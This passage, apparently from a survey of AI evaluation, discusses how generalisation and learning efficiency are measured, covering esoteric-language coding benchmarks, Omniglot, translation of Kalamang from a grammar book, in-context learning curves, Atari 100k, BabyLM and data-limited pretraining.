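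Studies from 2026 suggest that transfer depends heavily on the pair of subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning in each of four domains and tested them in the other three. Nine of the twelve pairs improved on the base model. Mathematics was the best domain to train on, with a gain of 25.9 points on general reasoning, but other training did little for mathematics, and training on database queries made it slightly worse. (These figures are statistical bounds on accuracy, not ordinary test scores.)

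*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found another asymmetry in small Qwen and Llama models. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but rewards from a program that checks for correct answers improved open-ended writing much less. If training on chat can bring out mathematical skill, some of what looks like transfer is probably ability the model already had from pretraining.

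### Programming languages with almost no public code

Science and programming are familiar to a language model, however it learned mathematics. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wanted a domain much further from the training data, so *EsoLang-Bench* uses esoteric programming languages, which people design as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change the numbers on it. A Befunge-98 program lies on a grid, and the computer can read it in any direction. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play.

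The benchmark has 80 short tasks, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. Top models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, so a failure in an esoteric language comes from the language rather than the task. The models received the language's documentation, and in one version of the test they could correct their program up to five times after seeing what went wrong. The best score in any esoteric language was 11.2%. Giving the models three worked examples raised scores by less than one point on average. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models failed mainly because they were unfamiliar with the languages, and that repeated attempts at a fix wouldn't overcome this.

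Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) soon overturned much of that in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave coding agents the same tasks in four of the languages. Each agent worked through all 80 tasks in one session, could run unlimited trial programs, and kept its files between tasks. For each task, it could submit a program to hidden tests up to three times.

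The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting under both designs, and also includes the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The second column gives the number of projects labelled with each language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Python has 684,596.

| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, up to five corrections | GPT-5.4 as an agent | GPT-5.4 mini as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
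| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 13.8% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 21.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages, while the open model Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. On a standard test of software repairs, all six agents scored within seven points of one another. Neither study covers GPT-6 or later models, but GPT-5.4 already scored close to the maximum.

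The best agents often succeeded by writing a program to generate code in the difficult language instead of writing that code directly. On one Brainfuck task, Opus's handwritten program failed. Opus then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, which was 13 times as long as the first attempt and passed. Using Python let Opus name memory cells and reuse parts that worked. When the researchers banned this approach, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 tasks to 29, and Opus's from 64 to 27.

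Sharma and colleagues then tried to teach the method to weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck tasks with or without written advice. A library of general-purpose Python code for generating Brainfuck, with no solutions in it, raised the total to 64. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. Sonnet could use the tools but hadn't managed to build them, and Haiku could do neither.

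The agents show broad generalisation on Chollet's scale, at least from one kind of programming to another. One could object that translating an unfamiliar problem into Python avoids the test of generalisation, but people also deal with new problems by turning them into familiar ones, and the agent still has to learn how Brainfuck behaves before it can generate code that works. The number of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved directly, 29, is a better estimate of how well it could write Brainfuck itself.

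### Showing that a domain is new

All of this assumes that the esoteric languages are new to the models, which outsiders can't check because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. Sharma and colleagues searched public code and found far less material in these languages than in mainstream ones, but they decline to claim that the languages are formally out-of-distribution. Brainfuck has been on the web for decades, and more than 2,000 public projects give a model plenty to learn from.

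A language's rarity isn't a good guide to its difficulty either. GPT-5.4 mini did worst on Brainfuck, the most common of the four languages, and far better on Whitespace, which is much rarer. Brainfuck is hard mostly because its programs are long and fragile. A low score in a rare language can therefore reflect the language's design, a lack of training data, or both.

Sharma and Chopra argue that no company would bother to train on languages with no commercial use. That was reasonable before March 2026, but a published benchmark gives companies a reason to do so, as the ARC puzzles did. Even if outsiders could search the training data for copies of the test items, they couldn't rule out such training, because standard filters miss reworded versions, as Spiesberger and colleagues found.

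The first of three partial remedies is to invent a domain, as Lake and Baroni did. A model can't have been trained on a newly invented language, but that language may still resemble a real one. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment with Pyth, a compressed relative of Python, in which worked examples raised a model's accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. They attribute the improvement to the model's existing knowledge of Python. Once an invented domain is published, later models can also be trained on it.

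Another option is to test a model on material newer than its training data. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) sorted programming tasks by release date and gave them to GPT-4o, which solved 52.0% of the Java tasks released before its training data ended and 32.8% of those released later. Its scores in Haskell and OCaml, which have less public code, were low and stable throughout. This suggests that the drop in Java came from contamination rather than from harder tasks, although a score that is already low has less room to fall. The tasks also have to be replaced when the next model comes out, because it may have trained on them. Even then, a later release date guarantees only that the exact task is new, and most new Java tasks resemble old ones.

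The most reliable remedy is to train a model on known data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model trained only on English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) takes the same approach with an earlier cutoff. Unless misdated text slipped in, everything invented after the cutoff is new to such a model, including every programming language. A researcher could put a few lines of Python in its prompt and know that any skill it showed came from those lines and from general abilities learned from the old text.

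Willison (2026) reports that Talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, and noted at its release that the training text wasn't yet public. Outsiders therefore have to trust its developers about what the text contains. Talkie is also far smaller than the leading commercial models. If it fails to learn Python from a prompt, the cause could be its size as easily as its training text, and we couldn't infer from the result whether GPT-6 could learn something equally unfamiliar. Testing that would require a model of GPT-6's size with a published training set, and no company has released one.

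## Learning from a handful of examples: Omniglot and a language from one book

Few-example tests usually can't control a model's training as closely as Talkie's developers did. Instead, they use material the learner is unlikely to have seen, such as an obscure alphabet or language, and limit how much of it the learner gets.

### One drawing of a new letter

People can often learn a new concept from a single example, while the image classifiers of the early 2010s typically trained on hundreds or thousands of examples of each class. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced Omniglot, a dataset for comparing people and machines on more equal terms. It contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, with 20 drawings of each character, and records the pen strokes as well as the finished images.

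In the best-known test, the solver sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among drawings of 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing is wrong 95% of the time. Before the test, the AI systems trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets.

| Solver | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network built to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
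| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |
| Direct comparison of the two shapes | 38.8% |

The human error rate is probably a little too high, since the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy.

BPL, the researchers' own system, represents a character as a short program for drawing it, which specifies the strokes, their order and where they join. From the 30 training alphabets it learns which pen movements are common and how much two drawings of the same character tend to differ. Given a new character, it searches for programs that could have produced the image and keeps the five best. It then refits those programs to each of the 20 candidates and picks the candidate they fit best. When the researchers limited BPL to one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%.

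BPL had a big advantage over the networks because its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes. In Chollet's terms, it started with more of the solution in its priors. The researchers defended this by arguing that people know about drawing too, and that most people learn new letters after meeting only one or a few alphabets. When they cut the training set to five alphabets, BPL's error rate was still 4.0% to 4.3%, while the standard network's rose to between 22% and 24%.

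### Why classification wasn't enough

Someone who has learned a new letter can recognise it, write it, break it down into strokes and make up another letter in the same style. Lake and his co-authors wanted a single model that could do all of this, so classification is only one of Omniglot's five tasks.

They scored the other four with "visual Turing tests", in which judges compared human and machine drawings and tried to pick out the machine's. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would be right 50% of the time. They were right 52% of the time when BPL made new drawings of a character, 49% when it invented a character to fit a given alphabet, and 51% when it invented one freely. Judges did better, at 59%, when they could watch the strokes appear in order.

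Researchers worked on the classification task and largely ignored the rest. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed three years of work and found no new algorithm that had attempted all five tasks. A network trained only to tell characters apart can't draw one, so a low error rate was not evidence that it had learned the flexible kind of concept Lake and his colleagues had in mind.

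Much of the progress on classification also came from easier versions of the test. One popular version mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and added rotated copies to bring the number of training characters to 4,800. Prototypical networks, a leading method, had an error rate of 4.0% on that version. When Lake and colleagues retrained the method for the original test, its error rate was 13.7%, and with only five training alphabets it was about 30%. Another network beat people on characters from a single alphabet, with an error rate of 1.5%, but only after training on rotated and distorted copies.

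This didn't change much in the next few years. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most published work still used the easier version. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) describes recent methods as almost perfect at Omniglot classification and offers a harder replacement, a program that generates images of printed characters. Omniglot is an even weaker test of today's large models because its images have been public for more than a decade, and a model that recognises a character may have seen the alphabet before.

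### A language from one book

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), which tests whether a model can learn Kalamang from its prompt. Kalamang is a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. It isn't closely related to any widely spoken language, so knowing a language like Indonesian wouldn't help much.

The prompt can include the linguist Eline Visser's grammar of about 500 pages, a word list, and 375 sentences with English translations. The model then translates new sentences into or out of English. The whole grammar was too long for most models in 2023, so the first tests used extracts.

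The usual score, chrF, measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives partial credit for a word with the right stem but the wrong ending.

Tanzer learned Kalamang from the book himself to provide a human baseline, because no native speaker had learned it that way. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, looking things up in the sentence pairs and on the internet. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives his score for English to Kalamang as 57.0 and that of the best of the first models tested as 45.8. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole book at once, scored 59.1 in 2024.

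The next table shows later scores for translation from English to Kalamang. The Llama figures come from Meta's *Llama 4* page, and the rest from *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company MiniMax.

| Model | No materials | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | — |
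| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | — | 54.0 | 50.8 |

MiniMax argues that its rivals' higher scores without any materials suggest they had trained on some Kalamang. They may have, but a model can also gain points by copying people's names from the English sentence. Either way, most of each model's score depended on the material in the prompt.

Gemini's lead over Tanzer isn't good evidence that it learned Kalamang better than he did. The test has only 50 sentences in each direction, and when Shaw and colleagues ran it on GPT-4.1, they estimated that the model's score of 58.2 was uncertain by about three points either way. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that Tanzer, the human baseline, may have learned from the test sentences as he went along. He also wasn't fluent in Kalamang, yet Google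 had him rate both the model's translations and his own.

### Rules or example sentences

A grammar book contains example sentences and general explanations of the grammar. In one example, *bal se sorat na* means roughly "the dog ate the fish". *Bal* is the dog, *sor* is the fish, and the ending *-at* marks the fish as the thing being eaten. A reader who understands the book's explanation of such endings can add *-at* to a noun they have never seen with it, rather than only reusing *sorat* by imitating the example.

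Aycock and colleagues separated the two kinds of material and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of Google's model. They scored the translations with chrF++, which also accounts for word order, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
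| Only its examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only its explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Only a word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations take up about four fifths of the book but add almost nothing to the examples. They made no useful difference to translation into English. They seem to add 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but this gain shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid the examples out more neatly, with a label for each part of a word. A few hundred words of well-chosen examples produced better translations into Kalamang than the entire book did (last row).

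The explanations helped when they were the only material, but a word list alone helped more. The explanations also contain many Kalamang words, and across all the prompts, the score correlated closely with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared somewhere in the prompt. The researchers found no significant benefit from the explanations beyond this extra vocabulary.

Later work also found that the grammar helped less than the sentence pairs. Shaw and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 in chrF with the grammar alone, 56.7 with sentence pairs alone and 58.2 with both. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained small models to translate using dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages. For English to Kalamang, removing the grammar passages lowered the score by 1.5 points,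 while removing the sentence pairs lowered it by 7.3 and removing the dictionary entries by 8.4. This is a weaker test of the grammar, since each prompt contained only two passages from it.

MTOB scores are therefore poor evidence that a model can read a general rule and apply it, though the models may still do more than imitate. A model could work out from a dozen sentences that *-at* marks the object, which would itself be an abstraction. A researcher could test this by removing every sentence containing *sorat*, leaving in other nouns with the same ending, and checking whether the model still produced *sorat*. Aycock and colleagues didn't run this test, which would be the Kalamang version of the "jump" test in SCAN.

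They did try something related, asking Gemini to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a copy with two neighbouring words swapped. With the book or its examples in the prompt, it did only about seven percentage points better than with nothing, whereas it was almost always right in English. That suggests it hadn't learned much about Kalamang word order. (Some of the swapped sentences may have been acceptable Kalamang, as none of the researchers speaks it.)

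The fault may lie partly with grammar books. Shaw and colleagues had a linguist use a grammar and a dictionary to translate 102 sentences into Kanuri, a Central African language he hardly knew. His translations scored 19.3 in chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the same material and 19.2 with only the dictionary and the grammar's example sentences. Kanuri speakers judged both the linguist's and the model's translations far less natural than a native speaker's. The test involved only one linguist and a hard set of sentences, but he evidently couldn't use the grammar's explanations to write good Kanuri either.

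Training can make a model better at using such material. In Šnajdr and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the average chrF score on five languages left out of training from 18 to 27, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 9. Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning on the languages used in training. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained a model on mathematics. These were small models, and none of the studies of grammar books used a leading model of 2026, which might make better use of the explanations.

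### How to read an accuracy curve

MTOB provides a large amount of material at once. To measure how quickly a model learns, a tester can vary the number of examples in the prompt and plot accuracy against that number.

Suppose ★ is an invented operation, with a ★ b = a + 2b, and one of the test questions is 6 ★ 4. The answer is 14. If the only example is 3 ★ 1 = 5, the solver might reasonably guess that the rule is 2a − b, which gives 8. A second example, 4 ★ 2 = 8, rules out that rule.

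The tester writes prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and more examples, and asks the same new questions after each. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, unlike in the learning curves for training. As with those curves, the score for each number of examples should ideally be an average over several random sets of examples.

Four features of the curve are informative:

- **The starting height** is the accuracy with no examples. If it is well above chance, the model already knew something about the task.
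- **The rise** shows how many examples the model needs. A solver that finds the rule should improve sharply once the examples rule out the alternatives. A long, slow climb may mean that it is matching each question to the most similar example, since a close match becomes likelier as the examples pile up.
- **The plateau** is where more examples stop helping. If it lies well below 100%, the model either hasn't found the rule or can't apply it reliably.
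- **A fall** at the end means that the extra examples are getting in the way.

An ARC puzzle is also a few-example task, but the number of demonstrations is fixed at about three, so it gives only one point on such a curve.

### Curves for rules the model hasn't met

*MatheMagic* (2025) altered the rules of mathematics and gave models 0 to 512 examples of the new rules. GPT-5 improved steadily and levelled off at around 32 examples. Two very small Qwen models never learned from the examples, and Llama 3 8B improved at first but got much worse beyond 128. The study also rescored the answers, accepting any that were consistent with the examples. This is fairer when there are only a few examples, because a model can reasonably infer from 3 ★ 1 = 5 that the answer to the question above is 8.

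Other studies found plateaus at different points, or none at all. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which used algebra tasks, accuracy levelled off at about 10 examples and usually declined beyond 50. *MIR-Bench* (2025) found that extra examples generally helped, except when the hidden rule was very simple or very hard. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) reports that the effect varied between models even on one task, predicting chemical reactions. More examples helped GPT-4.1, hurt Claude 3.5 Haiku and had no clear effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

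The amount of information in one example also varies. The same study gave models a DNA translation task with either 64 examples of length 100 or 4 examples of length 1,600. Each prompt contained 6,400 units of sequence, but GPT-4.1 scored 36.9% with the short examples and 25.6% with the long ones.

Few studies test people and models on the same rules. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o3-mini two artificial grammars that an earlier experiment had used with people. Both models improved over six blocks of examples, as people had, and both did better on the same grammar. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) used hidden rules such as "same shape as a yellow object" and compared the learners' accuracy throughout the task. Overall, a language model's answers matched people's more closely than did those of a Bayesian model designed to explain how people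 learn such rules.

These results show that the models have difficulty with the same rules as people and improve in a similar pattern. They are weaker evidence that the models learn as efficiently as people. In the second study, for instance, the researchers had already fine-tuned the language model on other rules of the same kind.

### What the model knew before the first example

A steep curve can also reflect what a model learned in pretraining, as *ConlangBench* (2026) shows for constructed languages. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on translations, so its curves plot scores against the amount of training text, not the number of examples in a prompt. On languages that, like Esperanto, are based on existing ones, the model started with fairly high scores and improved smoothly. On wholly invented languages, its scores stayed low for the first 16,000 tokens and then climbed steeply. A tester who stopped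 at 10,000 tokens might have concluded that the model couldn't learn them.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) goes further by removing human language from pretraining. Its model trained only on artificial sequences, each generated by a different random set of rules, and then read real text in its prompt. The paper measures how well the model predicted the next byte, which is roughly a letter in English. Guessing uniformly among all possible bytes scores 8 bits per byte, and lower is better. After a million bytes of a language, the model scored between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language.

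So a model can learn a good deal of a language's structure from the prompt alone, without earlier training on any language. But predicting letters doesn't require knowing what the text means, and a million bytes of English is around 170,000 words, far more text than the 375 sentence pairs in MTOB. Those pairs are useful to a model largely because it has already been trained on English.

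## Learning under a fixed budget: Atari 100k and BabyLM

Fixed-budget tests count a model's pretraining data, which few-example tests leave out. In these tests, every system starts from random weights, gets the same amount of experience, and is scored on what it has learned by the end.

A fixed budget rules out the leading commercial models, whose training has already exceeded any such limit many times over. The systems tested are small, and each learns one game or one language.

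### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari 2600 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames, which *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) equates to about two hours of play.

A good score is 30 in one game and 30,000 in another, so researchers convert each result to a common scale:

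> human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On the human-normalised scale, random play gets 0% and the human reference player gets 100%. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 points and the human scores 12.1. The agent DreamerV3 scores 82, so its normalised score is (82 − 0.1) / (12.1 − 0.1), or 683%.

These are DreamerV3's results on the first nine games in alphabetical order. Its scores come from *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a competing agent, and the reference scores come from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

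| Game | Random | Human | DreamerV3 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,118 | 13% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 97 | 5% |
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 683 | 89% |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 8,503.3 | 1,062 | 10% |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 398 | 52% |
| Battle Zone | 2,360.0 | 37,187.5 | 20,300 | 52% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 683% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 10 | 29% |
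| Chopper Command | 811.0 | 7,387.8 | 2,222 | 21% |

DreamerV3 beats the human on only one of these games, Boxing, but that result lifts its mean above the human level, to 106%. Without Boxing the mean is 34%, and the median across all the games is 29%. Many papers, including *From Observations to Events* (2026), now also report the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. Dropping the top two and bottom two games here gives 33%.

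### Learned models and reused data

Agents have improved in two main ways, and both get more learning out of the same 100,000 decisions.

One approach is to learn a model of the game. Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, trained a network to predict the next frames and the points scored, then practised inside that network's predictions. It occasionally returned to the real game to collect new data. Only moves in the real game count towards the budget, so the simulated practice does not, much as thinking time does not count in ARC-AGI-3. SimPLe's median score was only about 14% of the human score.

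EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues presented in 2021, also learned a model, but used it to search through possible continuations before each move, as a chess program does. It learned to predict a compact summary of the game's state and checked its predictions against what happened next. Its mean score was 194.3% and its median 109.0%, so it beat the human reference on more than half the games.

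The other approach is to train more often on stored moves. An agent that does this too much tends to overfit to its early, clumsy play and stop improving. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) takes this approach and has no model of the game to practise in. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) credits BBF's performance to techniques such as periodically resetting the network and gradually changing the training settings. After a reset, the agent keeps its record of past play and learns from it again with partly fresh weights. BBF's interquartile mean score was just above the human level.

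Even so, scores on some games have hardly improved. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) compared BBF with a combination of BBF and MeanQ, a method that averages the estimates of several networks. The combined agent raised the average score from 1,092 to 1,205 on Alien and from 214 to 292 on Amidar, though the gain on Alien is small compared with the variation between its five runs. A person scores about 7,100 on Alien and 1,700 on Amidar, so the combined agent's normalised score is roughly 15% on each.

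### Who the human is

The human score comes from a professional player, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the baseline as a person given two hours with the game. There are good reasons to distrust the comparison between human and agents, although two hours seems to match the agents' budget.

The reference player, whose score is set at 100%, was far below the limit of human skill. On the same scale, human world records average 123,000% across a larger collection of Atari games. An agent called LBC, which had far more than two hours of play, averages 11,236%, but reaches only 77% on a scale where the world record is 100%. Record holders also practised for much longer than two hours, so their scores don't measure how quickly people learn.

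For sample efficiency, the bigger problem is that the human and the agent start with different advantages. The human already knows that a ball bounces, that ladders are for climbing and that it's usually bad to touch a monster, while the agent has to learn all of this from coloured pixels. But the agent benefits from the work of researchers, who have been designing and tuning agents on the same 26 public games since 2020, and the budget doesn't count their trial and error. Giving both players two hours equalises playing time, but in Chollet's terms it leaves the priors uncontrolled on both sides.

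### A child's ration of words

BabyLM, an annual contest first held in 2023, has entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The larger figure is roughly what a child has heard by age 13. BabyLM's organisers compare this with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word the 13-year-old has heard.

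The organisers supply a collection of text, which entrants may replace with their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 version contained about 29 million words from recorded conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. The rest came from other dialogue and an encyclopedia in simple English.

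The main grammar test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%. The test suits models too small to follow instructions because it only compares probabilities.

The winners' names matter less than their methods:

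| Year | Winner, 100 million words | Winner, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT: each layer of the network draws on a mix of all earlier layers | ELC-BERT |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT: learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one | GPT-BERT |
| 2025 (language tasks) | Simple Diffusion: restores text with varying amounts hidden | AMLM-Hard-Decay: hides the words that the model finds hardest |

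In 2025 the organisers gave separate awards for resembling people, for instance in which words take longer to read. CLASS-IT and MoEP won those.

The 2025 BabyLM results were modest. In the larger track, GPT-BERT, retrained as a baseline under that year's rules, scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for Simple Diffusion. In the smaller track, AMLM-Hard-Decay beat the best baseline by one point. Many entrants tried a curriculum, which presents easy text first, but changes to the network or the training task worked better.

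*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as it stood on 8 September. This leaderboard is separate from the workshop's awards. The team's own entry led with 42.25, and the best entry from another team scored 41.80. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine designed the leading entry, running the experiments and choosing what to try next.

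The leaderboard score is an average of nine measures, and several of them show how little the models have learned. Yang and colleagues compare ten entries, which scored between 36.1 and 40.7 on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5. On BLiMP, their scores ranged from 67.1 to 73.1.

### How close the models come to people

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from the contest's first three rounds and related studies. GPT-BERT had the best BLiMP scores, with 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. An individual person scores close to 90%, and a group's pooled answers reach 96%.

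*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the new leaderboard in May was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. This is lower than the 2024 figure, but the rules and training text have changed since then, so the difference doesn't mean that methods have got worse.

Charpentier and colleagues found that some 2025 BabyLM entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which was trained on trillions of words. But BLiMP mostly covers common constructions. Bazin and colleagues describe much worse results on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar.

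To turn statements into questions, children have to learn a rule that depends on the structure of the sentence, not the order of its words. "The dog that is barking is hungry" becomes "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who moved the first "is" to the front would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Small models hardly beat chance on tests of question formation, and training on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help.

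The small models also lack in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace the fine-tuning tests with prompts but gave up because the models couldn't reliably learn from them. They cite research in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The Kalamang test depends on this ability, so it can't be used on a BabyLM model.

The ratio of 10,000 to one exaggerates how wasteful large models are, because Chinchilla's extra words taught it far more than a 13-year-old's grammar, including a good deal of chemistry, law and computer code. BabyLM tests how little text a model needs to learn grammar. So far, models trained on 100 million words have learned most of the grammar for common sentences but almost none for some rare ones.

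### What a word count leaves out

A child learns from more than the words it hears. Parents also point at things, respond to what the child tries to say, and repeat themselves when the child looks puzzled. Bazin and colleagues note that a word heard on television may not be worth as much as one from a parent. By this argument, a model trained on as many words as a child hears gets much less information than the child does.

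BabyLM has tried to supply some of what is missing by letting models train on captioned images in one track and practise with a larger "teacher" model in another. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry with images beat the organisers' baselines and no interactive entry beat those in the ordinary 100-million-word track. The organisers have since merged both tracks into the text-only ones. These results are weak evidence that sight and conversation don't matter. The image track had very few entrants and used a fixed image encoder that may have held them back, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects and hearing people name them.

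Other differences favour the model. Everything a young child hears is speech, but transcribed speech made up only about 58% of the second BabyLM collection and about 19% of the text used for GPT-BERT's 2024 entry. Two thirds of that entry's text came from outside sources, including a collection written by a language model. Under the current rules, text from a teacher model counts towards the limit, but the text the teacher was trained on doesn't. A model can therefore train on 10 million words chosen or simplified by another model that was trained on far more text.

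The mix of speech and writing seems to matter less than one would expect. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take such results as a sign that the models learn differently from children. That may be right, though researchers disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them.

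In the first two rounds of BabyLM, entrants could train on their text as many times as they liked. The organisers defended this by arguing that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody had justified this reasoning, and that it builds a strong assumption about the mind into the contest.

Since 2025 the organisers have limited the total number of words a model sees in training, counting repeats, to ten times the size of the collection, or 100 million words in the smaller track and one billion in the larger. They now consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, and they had noticed in 2024 that teams with more computing power did better. Even ten full repetitions are unlike a child's experience. A model trained on a 100-million-word collection may process up to a billion words, so "as many words as a child" refers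 only to the size of the collection.

### More learning from the same text

Companies have a practical interest in the same question, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates unique tokens from total training tokens, which are the unique tokens multiplied by the number of passes. Ten passes over 100 million tokens are less useful than one pass over a billion unique tokens, but standard formulas for planning a training run treat them the same. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that repeated text is almost as useful as new text for up to four passes, after which the benefit falls quickly.

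The clearest measured gain comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens and placed no limit on computation. Their best recipe combined four things:

- repeated passes over the text
- stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely
- larger models
- an ensemble, meaning several separately trained models whose predictions are averaged

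The baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match this recipe, or about a billion tokens instead of 200 million. This figure is partly an extrapolation, since it estimates where performance would level off with ever larger models and ensembles. But much of the gain is available in practice, since a single model an eighth of the ensemble's size kept 83% of the benefit from ensembling. On a collection of mathematical text, the recipe was 17.5 times as data-efficient as ordinary continued training.

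Slowrun, a 2026 benchmark, is a contest to learn from 100 million tokens of web text with almost unlimited computation. BabyLM has the same data budget, but it limits how often a model can repeat its training data, which would rule out much of what works in slowrun. A slowrun record would therefore be weak evidence about how children learn.

A fivefold reduction in the text needed for training matters a lot to a company that is running out of text, but it is small compared with a ratio of 10,000, even allowing for everything else that large models learn.

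### Small networks trained on ARC puzzles

A third kind of budget is the small number of grid puzzles in ARC-AGI. The original set has only 800 public puzzles, and some researchers train networks on them from random weights, without using a language model.

| System | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 weights | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | 7 million weights | 45% | 8% |
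| Vakde's model | 8-layer transformer | 44% | 7% |

Chollet and colleagues describe how CompressARC trains a new network on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes to find the shortest description of the demonstrations, then discards the network. TRM trains on many puzzles and improves each answer over up to 16 revisions.

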